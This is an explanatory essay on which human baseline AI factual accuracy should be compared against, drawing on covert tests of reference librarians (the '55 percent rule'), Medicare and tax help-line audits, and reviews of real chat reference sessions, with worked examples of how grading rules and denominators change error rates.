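# What Human Baseline Should AI Factual Accuracy Be Compared Against?

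## What comparing AI with human accuracy involves

People now ask AI chatbots many of the factual questions they used to take to reference books, help lines and librarians, and chatbots sometimes give false answers. Whether a chatbot's error rate is high depends on how often the alternative is wrong. This is the reason for comparing an AI system with a human baseline, which is the measured accuracy of a specified group of people on specified questions under specified conditions.

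Asked when women in Switzerland got the vote, someone working alone from memory may recall only that it was surprisingly late, and guess. A librarian with five minutes will probably check an encyclopedia and answer 1971, the year Swiss men approved women's suffrage at the federal level. A historian with a day would add that the canton of Vaud had let women vote on cantonal matters since 1959, and that Appenzell Innerrhoden refused to until a court overruled it in 1990. A reference work checked by an editor may give all three dates, but readers must work out for themselves which one they need.

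Each of these four is a possible human baseline, and an AI system could easily beat one and lose to another. "Human accuracy" has no definite value until someone specifies who answers, which questions they get, how much time and which tools they have, how a grader marks the answers, and what the denominator of the accuracy rate is.

### Who answers, and with what help

The people a researcher measures may not be the people a user would otherwise ask. The incumbent is the person, service or publication that the AI system would replace or compete with in a given use. For a schoolchild at ten in the evening, the incumbent is probably a guess or a web search. For a public library considering a chatbot for its website, it is the staff at the desk. A historian with a free day is almost never the incumbent, because almost nobody has one available to ask.

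Some baselines aren't based on an incumbent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for judging how close AI systems are to human-level ability, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That baseline suits a question about what people in general can do, but it would be of little use to the library, whose visitors don't get their answers from a random sample of adults.

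Under the same framework, people and AI systems should get the same instructions, response format and external tools. This is a fair test of ability, but it can be unrealistic. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of short factual questions, gives models no search tool, in order to measure what they can recall unaided. A librarian tested under that rule would have to work without the catalogue and search engine that librarians use when they help the public.

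The tools people use in a human baseline may include AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build and improve AI agents, let its human participants use an AI coding assistant. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in experimental research, gave its experts an AI model to do the coding but barred AI help with designing experiments or interpreting results. Both call the result a baseline. Neither is about factual questions, but the same choice arises for the librarian, who may well use a chatbot at work. Comparing chatbots with people requires a librarian who works without one, while someone deciding whether to replace a help desk needs a baseline from the desk as it currently runs, including any chatbot the staff use.

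Because these choices affect the result so much, a baseline is only usable if its makers write them down. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, calls for testers to report the number of human participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also calls for them to report any important differences between the human and AI tests. It gives the example of a test in which people were graded only on questions in their own field, while the model had to answer every question.

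### Which questions

A high error rate may reflect hard questions more than a weak answerer. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra (the safety report released with the model), OpenAI tested factual accuracy on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors. The company warns that error rates on these conversations will be much higher than in everyday use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used the same kind of conversation. Such a set is useful for comparing one model with the next, but the resulting error rate is not comparable to a help line's error rate on whatever its callers asked.

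Filtering questions can also bias a comparison between people and AI, even when both answer the same ones. Jackson and colleagues tested each candidate question on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough. If that process removes questions that are easy for models but not those that are easy for people, the set is harder for models than an unfiltered one would be, and people who took it would have an advantage of unknown size.

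Selection also affects the questions that people ask humans. Many people go to a librarian only after their own search has failed, so librarians probably get harder questions than chatbots do. If so, comparing each on the questions they normally receive would be unfair to the librarians. The remedy is to give both the same questions and report where the questions came from.

### Marking the replies

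A reply can be correct, be false, contain no answer, or refer the person elsewhere. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly under a stated grading rule, and the wrong-answer rate is the share of all questions answered incorrectly. "I don't know" and refusals both count as non-answers, which don't inform the person asking but don't give them false information either. How harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer varies a good deal from one use to another.

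A referral also withholds the answer, but it can help the person asking if it's a good one ("the Federal Archives in Bern will have it") and waste their time if it isn't, so referrals need a separate count wherever the records allow one. The closest equivalent in AI testing is what *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models' knowledge, calls constructive abstention, in which a model that can't answer tells the user how to find reliable information. But the benchmark sorts replies only into aligned, hallucinated and abstained, so it doesn't count useful referrals separately.

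Graders compare replies with an answer key, the set of answers they treat as correct. If the key for the Swiss question contains only 1971, they mark 1990 wrong, although it is defensible as the year when women could finally vote everywhere and at every level. Jackson and colleagues would grade "the early 1970s" as partially correct, their category for replies that are accurate but lack the required level of detail. A stricter rule would count the same reply as wrong.

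Hesitant answers are harder to compare. The librarian might answer, "1959, I think, but do check." *HalluScore* (2026), a benchmark of false answers by language models, classes a wrong answer that shows uncertainty as an error, not a hallucination. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes grading instructions that treat vague wrong answers similarly. Such rules may be sensible for studying models, but they favour whichever side hedges more. If a wrong-answer rate counts the librarian's 1959 as wrong, it must also count a chatbot's hedged 1959 as wrong.

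A comparison also has to account for guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares most AI benchmarks to school exams that award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer, a blank or an "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. Jackson and colleagues tell models in advance that they should answer only when confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. People who answered the same questions without that instruction would presumably guess, as they learned to do at school, and the effect on their scores would then look like a difference in knowledge.

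### Two meanings of "hallucination rate"

Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, describes AI hallucinations as outputs that seem plausible but contain fabricated or inaccurate information, and argues that they differ in kind from human misinformation because no belief or intent lies behind them. That difference may matter for the choice of remedy, but not for a count of false answers, because a wrong date misleads the reader just as much whether it came from a chatbot or a librarian.

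The term "hallucination rate" has two common meanings with different denominators. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts all replies into correct answers, errors and abstentions, and uses the term for the share that are errors, which is the same as the wrong-answer rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version of the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues, divides wrong answers by all replies that were not fully correct (wrong, partial or missing). *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of AI systems' memory in healthcare, also leaves correct answers out of the denominator.

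Two invented help desks, each with 100 questions, show how far apart the two senses can be.

| | Desk A | Desk B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 60 | 85 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 10 |
| Non-answers | 22 | 4 |
| Referrals | 8 | 1 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 67% |

A caller to either desk has a one in ten chance of getting a false answer. Most callers would prefer Desk B, because it gets many more questions right and no more wrong. Yet its "hallucination rate" is 67%, meaning that in 67% of the cases where it didn't give the right answer, it gave a false one instead of admitting it didn't know. A newspaper could easily misreport this as two in three of all its answers being false. The rate is a useful measure of a desk's candour when it lacks the right answer, but it doesn't measure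 a caller's overall risk of being given a false one.

Anyone who knows the accuracy, a, can convert between the share of misses that are wrong answers, h, and the wrong-answer rate, which is h × (1 − a). For Desk B, that rate is 67% of 15%, or 10%. Without the accuracy, h is almost no help in estimating how often users get a false answer.

Accuracy also needs to be reported alongside the wrong-answer rate, because guessing can raise both. If the staff of Desk A guessed at the 30 questions they had left unanswered or passed on, and got three right, their accuracy would rise from 60% to 63%, but their wrong-answer rate would rise from 10% to 37%.

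### Errors per claim and errors per text

An encyclopedia article or a long chatbot reply can contain dozens of statements, so an error rate can be the share of claims that are wrong or the share of texts that contain an error. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), a study of AI systems that answer legal questions from retrieved documents, reports both the proportion of all claims that are hallucinated and the proportion of answers with at least one hallucinated claim. It also reports a strict version of each measure, which counts only claims that the evidence contradicts, not those it merely fails to support.

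The two units give very different numbers for the same text. Suppose a text holds k checkable claims and each is wrong with probability p. A single claim is right with probability 1 − p. If errors are independent, so that one wrong claim makes the next no more or less likely to be wrong, all k claims are right with probability (1 − p)^k. The share of texts with at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

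With p = 3% and k = 20, this is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. A reference work with 20 claims per article, 97% of them correct, would therefore have an error in nearly half of its articles. Conversely, if a share q of texts contains an error, the error rate per claim is 1 − (1 − q)^(1/k). A newspaper with errors in 46% of its articles may be as reliable as a chatbot with errors in 3% of its claims, if the articles contain about 20 claims each.

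Text length can even reverse a ranking. A writer who makes ten claims per text and gets 4% of them wrong has an error in about 34% of texts. This writer does worse than the reference work per claim but better per text. For this reason, NashNova Research's *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions for AI agents, recommends reporting both the per-claim and per-text error rates.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but someone who misreads one source may get four facts wrong in a row. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of chatbots answering questions about documents, reports that false statements cluster in the same replies, and *AgenticFinBench* computes its margins of error by resampling whole questions because claims within one response are correlated. Clustering pulls the true share of texts with an error below the formula's 46%. Suppose 100 texts of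 20 claims each contain 60 wrong claims in total. If every error falls in a different text, 60 texts contain one, but if the errors fill whole texts, only three do. Uneven text length also lowers the share. If half the texts hold five claims and half hold 35, the average is still 20, but the share with an error falls to about 40%. The formula is good enough to show why 3% of claims and 46% of texts shouldn't be compared directly, but a more precise comparison requires counting the errors in each text, as Das and colleagues do.

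A single document can use the same label for different measures. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses "hallucination rate" in one test for the percentage of factual claims with a minor or major error, and in another for the percentage of all questions answered incorrectly. It also reports the percentage of responses with at least one major error. A human error rate could be measured in any of these three ways, or in none of them.

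### At best and on an ordinary day

*TasteVal* had at least two experts attempt each task, paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours studying the field beforehand, and took the best attempt as the baseline. This is a reasonable way to find out what people can do, but taking the best attempt sets the baseline well above what one expert would typically achieve, even before counting the effect of the preparation. If two experts each independently answer a factual question correctly 70% of the time, at least one of them is right 91% of the time, but someone who consults only one of them gets a correct answer 70% of the time.

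A service's accuracy on an ordinary day is lower still, for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. The desk may be busy, the caller may phrase the question badly, the person on duty may have started last week, or the encyclopedia on the shelf may be an old edition. Sometimes nobody picks up the phone, so the caller gets no answer, but a test of the staff's knowledge would never record that. AI systems have a similar gap. OpenAI tested GPT-5 with web browsing on and off because ChatGPT can browse by default, while many queries from developers' own software run without it. A score from one setting doesn't apply to the other.

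Staff accuracy on an ordinary day is hard to measure because people who know about a test take more care than usual. Library researchers avoided this problem by posing as ordinary users and asking questions whose answers they already knew. The best-known finding from these covert tests is called the 55 percent rule.

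## Secret test questions put to librarians and help lines

According to the 55 percent rule, reference librarians (the staff who answer visitors' questions) get about 55% of factual and bibliographic questions right. Factual questions ask for a name, a figure or a description, and bibliographic ones ask for the details of a publication or a way to obtain it. Only some of the rest get false answers. In two large covert tests from the 1980s, librarians gave false answers to about 25% of the questions in one and 6% in the other. When they failed in other ways, they mostly gave a partial answer, directed the person to another source, or said they didn't know.

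### How a covert test works

Terence Crowley and Thomas Childers brought the method to libraries with *Information Service in Public Libraries* (1971). According to Whitlatch's *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services* (1989), Childers later said that he and Crowley had started a research tradition by accident and that later researchers had kept to roughly the same design. Researchers had done more than sixty such studies by the time Childers published *Scouting the perimeters of unobtrusive study of reference* (1991).

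Researchers write questions that have a documented answer and make sure that the libraries they plan to test own a source containing it, because a failure might otherwise reflect the collection more than the staff. They train stand-ins called proxies, often library science students, to visit or phone the library, ask a question as if for themselves, and write down the reply. They then compare the replies with their answer key.

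The proxy has to behave as a real user would, even when the reply is wrong. In *Whatever Happened to "Always Cite the Source?"* (2007), Agosto and Anderton describe phoning large public libraries with five simple questions. They thanked whoever answered and hung up, even when they knew the answer was wrong or incomplete, because they assumed a real caller wouldn't know.

Whether staff know about a test affects the result. *Obtrusive versus Unobtrusive Evaluation of Reference Service in Five Illinois Public Libraries* (Weech and Goldhor, 1982) compared open tests with secret ones and found a statistically significant difference. Secret tests can be hard to get approved by an ethics board, because library staff haven't consented to them. Also, usually only one person hears the reply, so nobody can check the proxy's record of it.

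Another common criticism is that proxies can't be sure whom they are talking to, and may question a member of the support staff instead of the reference librarian. This is a flaw in a study of librarians' competence. It is closer to a merit in a human baseline that represents the incumbent, because ordinary visitors can't tell the difference either and get their answers from whoever is at the desk.

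### The 390 questions of Hernon and McClure

Peter Hernon and Charles McClure gave the rule its name in *Unobtrusive Reference Testing* (1986). *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected* (Tewell, 2010) reviews their test. Hernon and McClure chose 26 public and academic libraries in the western, southern and midwestern United States, all in a federal programme that supplies libraries with government publications. They wrote 15 questions with answers in those publications. Over four months, graduate students asked all 15 at each library, putting seven to the reference librarians and eight to the specialists in government documents.

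That made 390 askings, of which the staff answered 241 correctly, or 62%. Whitlatch gives the exact counts for the other 149.

| Outcome | Askings | Share of all 390 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 241 | 61.8% |
| Wrong data | 96 | 24.6% |
| "Don't know", with no referral | 30 | 7.7% |
| Incorrect claim that the library had no source | 23 | 5.9% |

Of the failures, 64% were wrong data, 20% were "don't know" answers, and 15% were claims that the library had no source. Visitors care about the shares of all questions, which are much smaller, and about one visitor in four left with a false answer.

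The 23 incorrect claims about the collection are hard to classify. They look like non-answers because the librarian didn't give a false answer to the question, but the visitor still heard something false that probably discouraged them from looking further. Counting these cases as wrong answers raises the wrong-answer rate from 24.6% to 30.5%. Referrals, which librarians offered in 17% of all interactions, are also hard to classify because the published categories don't show how often a referral replaced an answer.

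The documents specialists answered 65% of their questions correctly, and the reference librarians answered 59% of theirs. The two groups got different questions, so it isn't clear that the specialists were better at answering questions.

The staff's searches took three to five minutes on average, whatever the question, and 89% of the correct answers came within five minutes. Hernon and McClure therefore proposed a second rule, that librarians spend no more than five minutes on most factual questions. The human baseline here is a person using a library for about five minutes in 1986, before the web existed.

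Hernon and McClure's own test found an accuracy of 62%. They arrived at the figure of 55% by combining this result with earlier covert studies, whose estimates ranged from 50% to 62%. Because 55% is a rounded summary of tests that used different questions in different libraries, it may not match the accuracy of any particular library service.

### Ten ways to grade a reply in Maryland

Dudak, in *The Myth of Half Right Reference*, tried to find out where the belief that librarians are half right came from. She followed a chain of articles that repeated the figure, several of them without a citation, back to a study of public libraries in Maryland, which Ralph Gers and Lillie Seward published in 1985. (Tewell credits Hernon and McClure with the rule, and the Maryland result happens to fall on almost exactly the same number.)

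In the summer and autumn of 1983, the Maryland researchers asked 60 library outlets the same 40 questions, for a total of 2,400 queries. They sorted the replies into ten levels. Gers and Seward counted only the top two levels as correct, while Dudak regraded all ten.

| Reply | Number | Share | Original grading | Dudak's grading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer, with source | 918 | 38.2% | Correct | Correct |
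| Correct answer, no source | 399 | 16.7% | Correct | Correct |
| Source where the answer can be found | 242 | 10.1% | Not correct | Correct |
| Partial answer, with source | 46 | 1.9% | Not correct | Partial |
| Partial answer, no source | 37 | 1.5% | Not correct | Partial |
| Directions within the library that lead to the answer | 202 | 8.4% | Not correct | Correct |
| Directions within the library that don't lead to it | 125 | 5.2% | Not correct | Incorrect |
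| No answer, directions to somewhere outside | 175 | 7.3% | Not correct | Correct |
| Incorrect answer | 136 | 5.7% | Not correct | Incorrect |
| No answer and no directions | 120 | 5.0% | Not correct | Incorrect |

Under the original grading, 54.9% of the librarians' replies were correct. Under Dudak's grading, 80.7% were correct, 3.4% partially correct and 15.9% incorrect. The difference of almost 26 percentage points comes entirely from the grading, since nobody disputes what the librarians said.

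Dudak is right that the original grading hides large differences between replies, since it puts a librarian who hands over the right book in the same class as one who gives a false answer. But her own "incorrect" class has a similar problem. It includes 120 replies that gave neither an answer nor directions and 125 that gave unhelpful directions. She calls the whole class, 15.9% of replies, "blatantly false", but only 5.7% of replies were outright wrong answers.

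Her main argument is that librarians now learn to teach people how to find information, so pointing someone to a source should count as success. This argument suits some libraries better than others. James Rettig, in *Evaluation of Public Services and Public Services Personnel* (ed. Allen, 1991), observes that public libraries try to answer adults' questions, while academic libraries are divided over whether to answer or instruct. The Maryland outlets were public libraries, so an adult who asked one of them a factual question in 1983 probably wanted the answer.

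From that visitor's point of view, the credit for the 242 replies that named a source seems fair. Someone already in the library needs only a few more minutes to look up the answer, although a caller may have to make a trip.

Directions within the library are less reliable. The librarians gave 327 people such directions, and in 125 cases, or 38%, the directions didn't lead to the answer. Dudak scores directions as correct only if they led to the answer, which is reasonable in a final tally. But a visitor walking to the shelf can't tell whether the directions are correct.

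The regrading is weakest in how it treats the 175 referrals to places outside the library. Dudak counts all of them as correct, but the Maryland categories don't record whether the other place had the answer. If these referrals failed as often as the directions within the library, about 67 were useless, and the total falls from 80.7% to 77.9%. If none gets credit, it falls to 73.4%.

About 55% of inquiries got a full answer, and about 73% got either the answer or a route known to lead to it. The 55% figure is a suitable baseline for a chatbot whose users want an immediate reply. If users are willing to read, the 73% figure is suitable, provided the chatbot also gets credit for linking to a page that contains the answer.

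Some researchers have designed their tests to give this kind of credit. Elzy, Nourie and their colleagues, who tested a university library, tried to estimate how often a user would either receive a complete and correct answer or "be led to" one. Juris Dilevko and Elizabeth Dolan, in a telephone test of Canadian public libraries, counted referrals as correct only if the other agency supplied the right answer. Following up each referral takes more work, but it's the only way to tell a useful one from a polite dismissal.

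### How the choice of questions sets the score

Hubbertz doubts that we can learn much about librarians from the 55 percent rule. According to Agosto and Anderton, his objection is that people who design covert tests commonly drop questions that nearly everyone gets right or nearly everyone gets wrong, because such questions don't help distinguish strong libraries from weak ones. Some staff answer the remaining questions correctly and some don't, so the average has to land somewhere in the middle.

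An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. In one town, library staff always answer 50 out of 100 typical questions correctly, answer another 30 correctly half the time, and never answer the last 20 correctly, so their accuracy is 65%. In a second town, the numbers are 80, 10 and 10, so accuracy is 85%. A researcher who keeps only the questions with mixed results will report 50% for both towns. The matching results would look like a general fact about librarians, but they would come entirely from how the researcher chose the questions.

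If Hubbertz is right, tests with unusually easy or hard questions should produce results well outside the usual range. Four telephone tests that Agosto and Anderton describe, including their own, fit this prediction fairly well.

| Test | Libraries | An example of the questions | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dilevko and Dolan | 21 public libraries in Canada | Is it legal to sell a certain petrol additive in Canada? | 34.2% |
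| Paskoff | 51 academic health and hospital libraries | Six factual questions | 63.4% |
| Partin | Rural public libraries | What is a nautical mile? | 81% |
| Agosto and Anderton | The 25 largest public library systems in the US and Canada | When is Valentine's Day? | 93.6% |

The libraries differ too, so the questions may not explain the whole spread. Dilevko and Dolan asked about topics then in the newspapers, which reference books would have been slow to cover, and found an accuracy of only 34.2% even after giving credit for successful referrals. Agosto and Anderton instead chose from a list of questions that library science students had asked by phone. All 25 libraries gave the right date for Valentine's Day, but only 20 gave the correct French word for "chiropractor". The same staff would presumably have scored 80% on a test made up of questions like the second.

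Of Agosto and Anderton's 125 calls, 117 got a correct answer, seven got a wrong one, and one was unclear. The person answering named no source in 86 calls (68.8%) and gave enough detail for the caller to find the source again in only seven calls. Eight of the 25 libraries gave the population of Montana without saying where the figure came from, though they had almost certainly looked it up. High accuracy makes this less serious, but most of the callers who got the seven wrong answers had no way to check them.

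Library staff with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. Paskoff's medical librarians answered 63.4% of questions correctly, and the staff in Hernon and McClure's 1986 test answered 61.8% correctly. But the medical librarians gave wrong answers in only 3.6% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the staff in the 1986 test. The medical librarians referred the caller elsewhere in 25.2% of cases and gave no answer in 7.8%, perhaps because people who work in hospitals are more cautious about guessing. A chatbot with 62% correct and 25% wrong would have matched the staff in the 1986 test, but given about seven times as many wrong answers as the medical librarians.

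Critics and defenders of the rule have also argued about how hard its questions were. Hernon and McClure described factual and bibliographic questions as among the easier kinds that librarians get. Librarians surveyed by Whitlatch at five academic libraries in Northern California said they knew less about the subjects of factual questions than about those of other questions, and used the relevant sources less often. Tewell adds that questions about government documents may need more expertise than most. Another critic, Schumacher, pointed out that including routine questions would greatly raise the accuracy rate. Reviews of questions that people really asked have indeed found accuracy above 90%.

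The tests also cover only a small part of what librarians do. Of the 256 questions Whitlatch could classify, 11.3% asked for a specific fact and 18% for a citation. The other 70.7% concerned a broader subject or how to use the library. Childers guessed that covert tests had covered about an eighth of the range of questions people ask. This is a strong objection to judging librarians by the 55 percent rule, but a weaker one to using the rule as a baseline for factual accuracy, because only the factual questions are relevant to that.

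Hubbertz argued that covert tests are better suited to ranking libraries than to measuring the quality of a service. Comparing a library with a chatbot is a kind of ranking, so a covert test could still support that comparison if both got the same questions.

### Calls to Medicare and tax help lines

Government help line staff have an easier task than librarians in one respect, because they answer questions about a single agency's rules and often have an approved answer on their screen. Auditors have tested them in much the same way, by posing as members of the public.

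In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has tested the telephone lines of Medicare, the public health insurance for elderly and disabled people. One of its 2004 *Medicare* reports covers the line for the public, and the other covers the call centres that doctors and other medical providers phone about billing. GAO (2006) repeated the test of the public line with 500 calls after Medicare began to cover prescription drugs. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) has tested the walk-in centres of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, most recently in *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026).

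| Service tested | Calls, questions or visits | Correct | Wrong | Partial, incomplete or off the point | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare line for the public, 2004 | 420 calls | 61% | 29% | Counted as wrong | 10% |
| Medicare line for the public, 2006 | 500 calls | About two-thirds | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Medicare lines for medical providers, 2004 | 300 calls | 4% | 54% | 42% | None recorded |
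| IRS walk-in centres, 2003 | 138 questions | 72% | 25% | Not separately reported | Not separately reported |
| IRS walk-in centres, 2025 | 91 visits | 36% | 31% | 21%, some of them wrong | 12% |

#### Medicare

To test the public help line in 2004, GAO's auditors wrote 20 questions based on the 100 topics that callers raised most often, then chose six. They asked each question 70 times, timing the calls to match the daily and weekly pattern of real ones. Medicare's managers confirmed the answer key.

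Accuracy varied widely by question. Staff answered correctly 81% of the time when asked whether someone with private supplementary insurance could also have a drug discount card, because a single script gave the answer. They were right only 20% of the time when asked whether a woman with three kinds of income qualified for a $600 credit. Most added up all her income without opening a second script, which explained that some of it didn't count.

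Chance variation among the 420 calls would shift the overall 61% by about five points either way. The choice of the six questions matters more. If the auditors had replaced the $600 question with one as easy as the supplementary insurance question, the result would have been about 71%.

The 29% of answers that GAO calls inaccurate were not all false. A correct answer about power wheelchairs had to mention both that a doctor must find the chair necessary and that the patient pays part of the cost, so GAO marked an answer inaccurate if it mentioned only the doctor. Medicare's managers objected to this rule. GAO replied that its criteria contained the minimum a caller needed to avoid being misled. On another question, about when to enrol in part of the programme, 20 employees said it was a personal decision and they couldn't answer. GAO counted these responses as inaccurate, but they are non-answers.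 Reclassifying them lowers the wrong-answer rate to at most 24%.

Some of the answers were certainly false. One employee read that a patient needs adequate "trunk strength" (upper-body strength) and told the caller that Medicare would pay for a wheelchair only if it fit in the trunk of the patient's car.

The line was open day and night, but it transferred some questions to contractors who kept office hours. Of the 42 calls that ended without an answer, 21 reached an office that had closed and another 16 were cut off, so the missing answers had little to do with what the staff knew.

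The line for medical providers did far worse. GAO's auditors asked four billing questions 75 times each, and 12 of the 300 replies were correct and complete. An earlier test of 61 calls, which GAO reported in 2002, had found 85% of replies incorrect or incomplete. The auditors took their questions from lists of frequently asked questions on the contractors' own websites, and let Medicare officials strike out any they thought unsuitable. But the staff had no scripts for providers' questions and had to search websites, manuals and bulletins, and some relied on paper. One document contained the auditors' exact question but gave only part of the answer there and the rest elsewhere.

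The 4% figure is still a misleading measure of how often these call centres were right. Another 42% of the replies were partly correct or incomplete, so a lenient grader would have given them 46%. Complex policy questions also made up only about 500,000 of the more than 21 million inquiries the centres received in a year. Most callers wanted to know whether a claim had gone through or a patient was eligible, which is easier to look up.

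In the 2006 test of the public line, staff answered about two-thirds of the calls accurately and completely. According to GAO's testimony, accuracy again varied widely by question. Staff were correct 90% of the time on who could get financial help, but much less often on which drug plan would cost a particular person least. Call centres run by the private companies that sold the drug plans did worse. GAO made 900 calls to ten of the largest companies in March 2006 and found accurate and complete answers in only 34% of the 864 calls it analysed.

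#### Tax questions

TIGTA's auditors visit IRS centres as anonymous taxpayers. In March and April 2003 they asked 138 questions about tax law, and TIGTA reported that staff answered 100 correctly and 34 incorrectly. TIGTA's *Taxpayer Experience at the Taxpayer Assistance Centers Could Be Improved* gives an accuracy of 51% for the 2002 filing season, 70% for 2003 and 67% for 2004. Accuracy was 66% in 2005, according to *Customer Accuracy at Taxpayer Assistance Centers Showed Little Improvement*, and 73% in 2006, according to *Customer Service at Taxpayer Assistance Centers Showed Improvement*. The 2006 test used 200 questions drawn from 47 scenarios.

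The recent tests are smaller. In the 2023 season, auditors made unannounced visits to 16 centres and found the help generally accurate (TIGTA, 2024). In 2024, staff helped auditors on 19 of 28 visits, and TIGTA (2025) judged eight of those 19 answers inaccurate or incomplete.

In 2025, TIGTA's auditors made 91 visits. Staff provided assistance in 61 of them and gave incorrect guidance in 28, which is TIGTA's headline error rate of 46%. In 19 other visits, the auditors had only a brief exchange, typically with a greeter at the front desk, and got a wrong or incomplete answer. Security guards turned them away nine times, and the centre was unexpectedly closed twice. The auditors therefore got a correct answer in 54% of the visits where staff provided assistance, but in only 36% of all visits.

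This doesn't prove that the IRS has become less accurate since 2006. The auditors chose centres near where they worked, so the sample wasn't random, and they asked only three questions. One question accounted for 20 of the 28 wrong answers. In it, a newly married person filing a joint return asked how to get their own share of any refund, after learning that their spouse's refund from the year before had gone towards unpaid taxes. Staff are supposed to answer such questions with a tool that leads them through the taxpayer's circumstances, but the auditors noticed that they didn't always use it. The 46% therefore reflects how staff used the tool on an ordinary day. A test that required them to use it would probably have given a better but less realistic result.

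Canada's auditors found even lower accuracy on the phone. For the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), they made 167 test calls between February and May 2025. Staff gave accurate answers to 17% of general questions about individual taxes, 56% of those about benefits and 54% of those about business taxes. (The auditors also tried six questions on the agency's own chatbot, which got two right, and on other public AI tools, which got five.)

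#### Why agencies report much higher accuracy

Agencies' checks of their own calls give very different results from auditors' tests. The Canada Revenue Agency has reported accuracy and call quality above 87% since 2019. In its briefing for the *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), the agency accepts the auditors' findings but points out that it evaluated over 100,000 calls in the previous year. In the United States, the White House (2006) answered GAO's second Medicare test by citing a monthly random sample of real calls, 93% of which had received accurate answers.

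Lenient grading explains some of the gap. In 2004, GAO found that the contractor who monitored the Medicare line could pass a call if the employee gave some correct information, even if it wasn't enough to answer the question. The contractor reported about 94% accuracy. In the same month, a study that Medicare commissioned used stricter criteria and found accuracy between 39% and 69% on questions about the drug card and drug benefit.

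But lenient grading doesn't seem to be the main explanation in Canada. The auditors regraded a sample of calls that the agency had already evaluated. On individual taxes, the agency had rated 87% of the calls accurate and complete, while the auditors rated 84% accurate and 74% complete. The difference in completeness is noticeable, but far too small to explain the gap between 87% and 17%.

Most of the rest probably comes from what people ask. The auditors also graded a representative sample of 153 recorded calls themselves. Staff were accurate 93% of the time when callers asked about their own individual tax accounts, but only 50% of the time on general questions about individual taxes. The 50% figure must rest on few calls, since general questions make up only about a fifth of those the agency answers. Many of the other callers wanted help getting into their online accounts. An auditor posing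 as a member of the public can't easily test staff on account questions, because the agency first asks callers to prove that the account is theirs.

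## Reviews of questions that people really asked

Librarians do much better when researchers sample questions that users brought to the service, instead of writing their own, and reviewers judge the answers the staff gave. One review of this kind found an accuracy of over 90%, about 35 percentage points above the 55 percent rule.

Chat services suit this design because their software usually keeps a transcript of each session, so reviewers can read the whole exchange afterwards. The librarian also had no reason to treat that user with special care. But nobody has prepared an answer key, so reviewers have to look up the answer or judge from experience whether the librarian's answer seems right.

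### Librarians at desks and in chat services

The result of over 90% comes from Saxton and Richardson's *Understanding Reference Transactions* (2002), a study of 13 public libraries in Southern California over three weeks in 1998. They invited 1,704 users to fill in a survey about a question they had asked, and 1,148 did so. The users and a panel of outside judges evaluated the service. According to *Peer review of chat reference transcripts* (Pomerantz, Luo and McClure, 2006), Saxton and Richardson counted an answer as accurate only if it was complete and correct and the librarian hadn't referred the user elsewhere. Hernon and McClure had used the same rule in their covert test.

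Radford and Connaway (2013), in *Not Dead Yet!*, looked at short factual questions in random samples of 850 sessions from 2004 to 2006 and 560 sessions from 2010 on QuestionPoint, an international chat service run by libraries. Librarians gave a correct and complete answer with a citation 78% of the time in the first sample and 90% in the second, a statistically significant rise. The standard is fairly demanding, since only 38% of replies in the Maryland covert test that Dudak regraded were correct and named a source.

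These percentages don't cover every factual question in the samples. The 2004–2006 sample contained 243, but its 141 correct answers are 78% of only about 181. The 2010 sample contained 179, and its 151 correct answers are 90% of about 168. The missing questions may be ones that nobody could fairly grade, such as those where the user left early. If they are included, the correct answers make up 58% of the factual questions in 2004–2006 and 84% in 2010. The true accuracy for each sample probably lies between its two percentages, which are much closer together in 2010.

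Pomerantz and his co-authors, including the McClure of the 55 percent rule, studied a chat service that North Carolina libraries launched in 2004. They removed names from transcripts and sent 12 to each of 38 librarians who worked on the service, making sure that no one got a session from their own library. The reviewers graded 428 sessions for accuracy.

| Reviewers' judgment | Share of all sessions | Share of sessions with an answer |
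| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete and correct | 52.3% | 62% |
| Correct but incomplete | 26.6% | 32% |
| Incorrect, in whole or in part | 4.9% | 6% |
| No answer | 16.1% | |

Pomerantz and colleagues add the first two rows to get nearly 80%, which they describe as splitting the difference between the 55% of the covert tests and Saxton and Richardson's 90%. But both of those figures count only complete answers, so the comparable result is 52.3%. Leaving out the sessions without an answer and accepting incomplete answers would give a more flattering 94%.

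Neither extreme is a good measure of factual accuracy. Some sessions ended without an answer because the question was obscene or the technology failed, and in others the librarian made a suitable referral or promised to reply by email. Users also asked for research help and book recommendations, and it is hard to say when an answer to such a request is complete. Public librarians gave complete and correct answers in 62% to 70% of their sessions, depending on which kind of library's website the user had come from, while academic librarians did so in 40% to 43%. Pomerantz and colleagues suggest that academic librarians may hold back part of an answer so that students do some of the research themselves.

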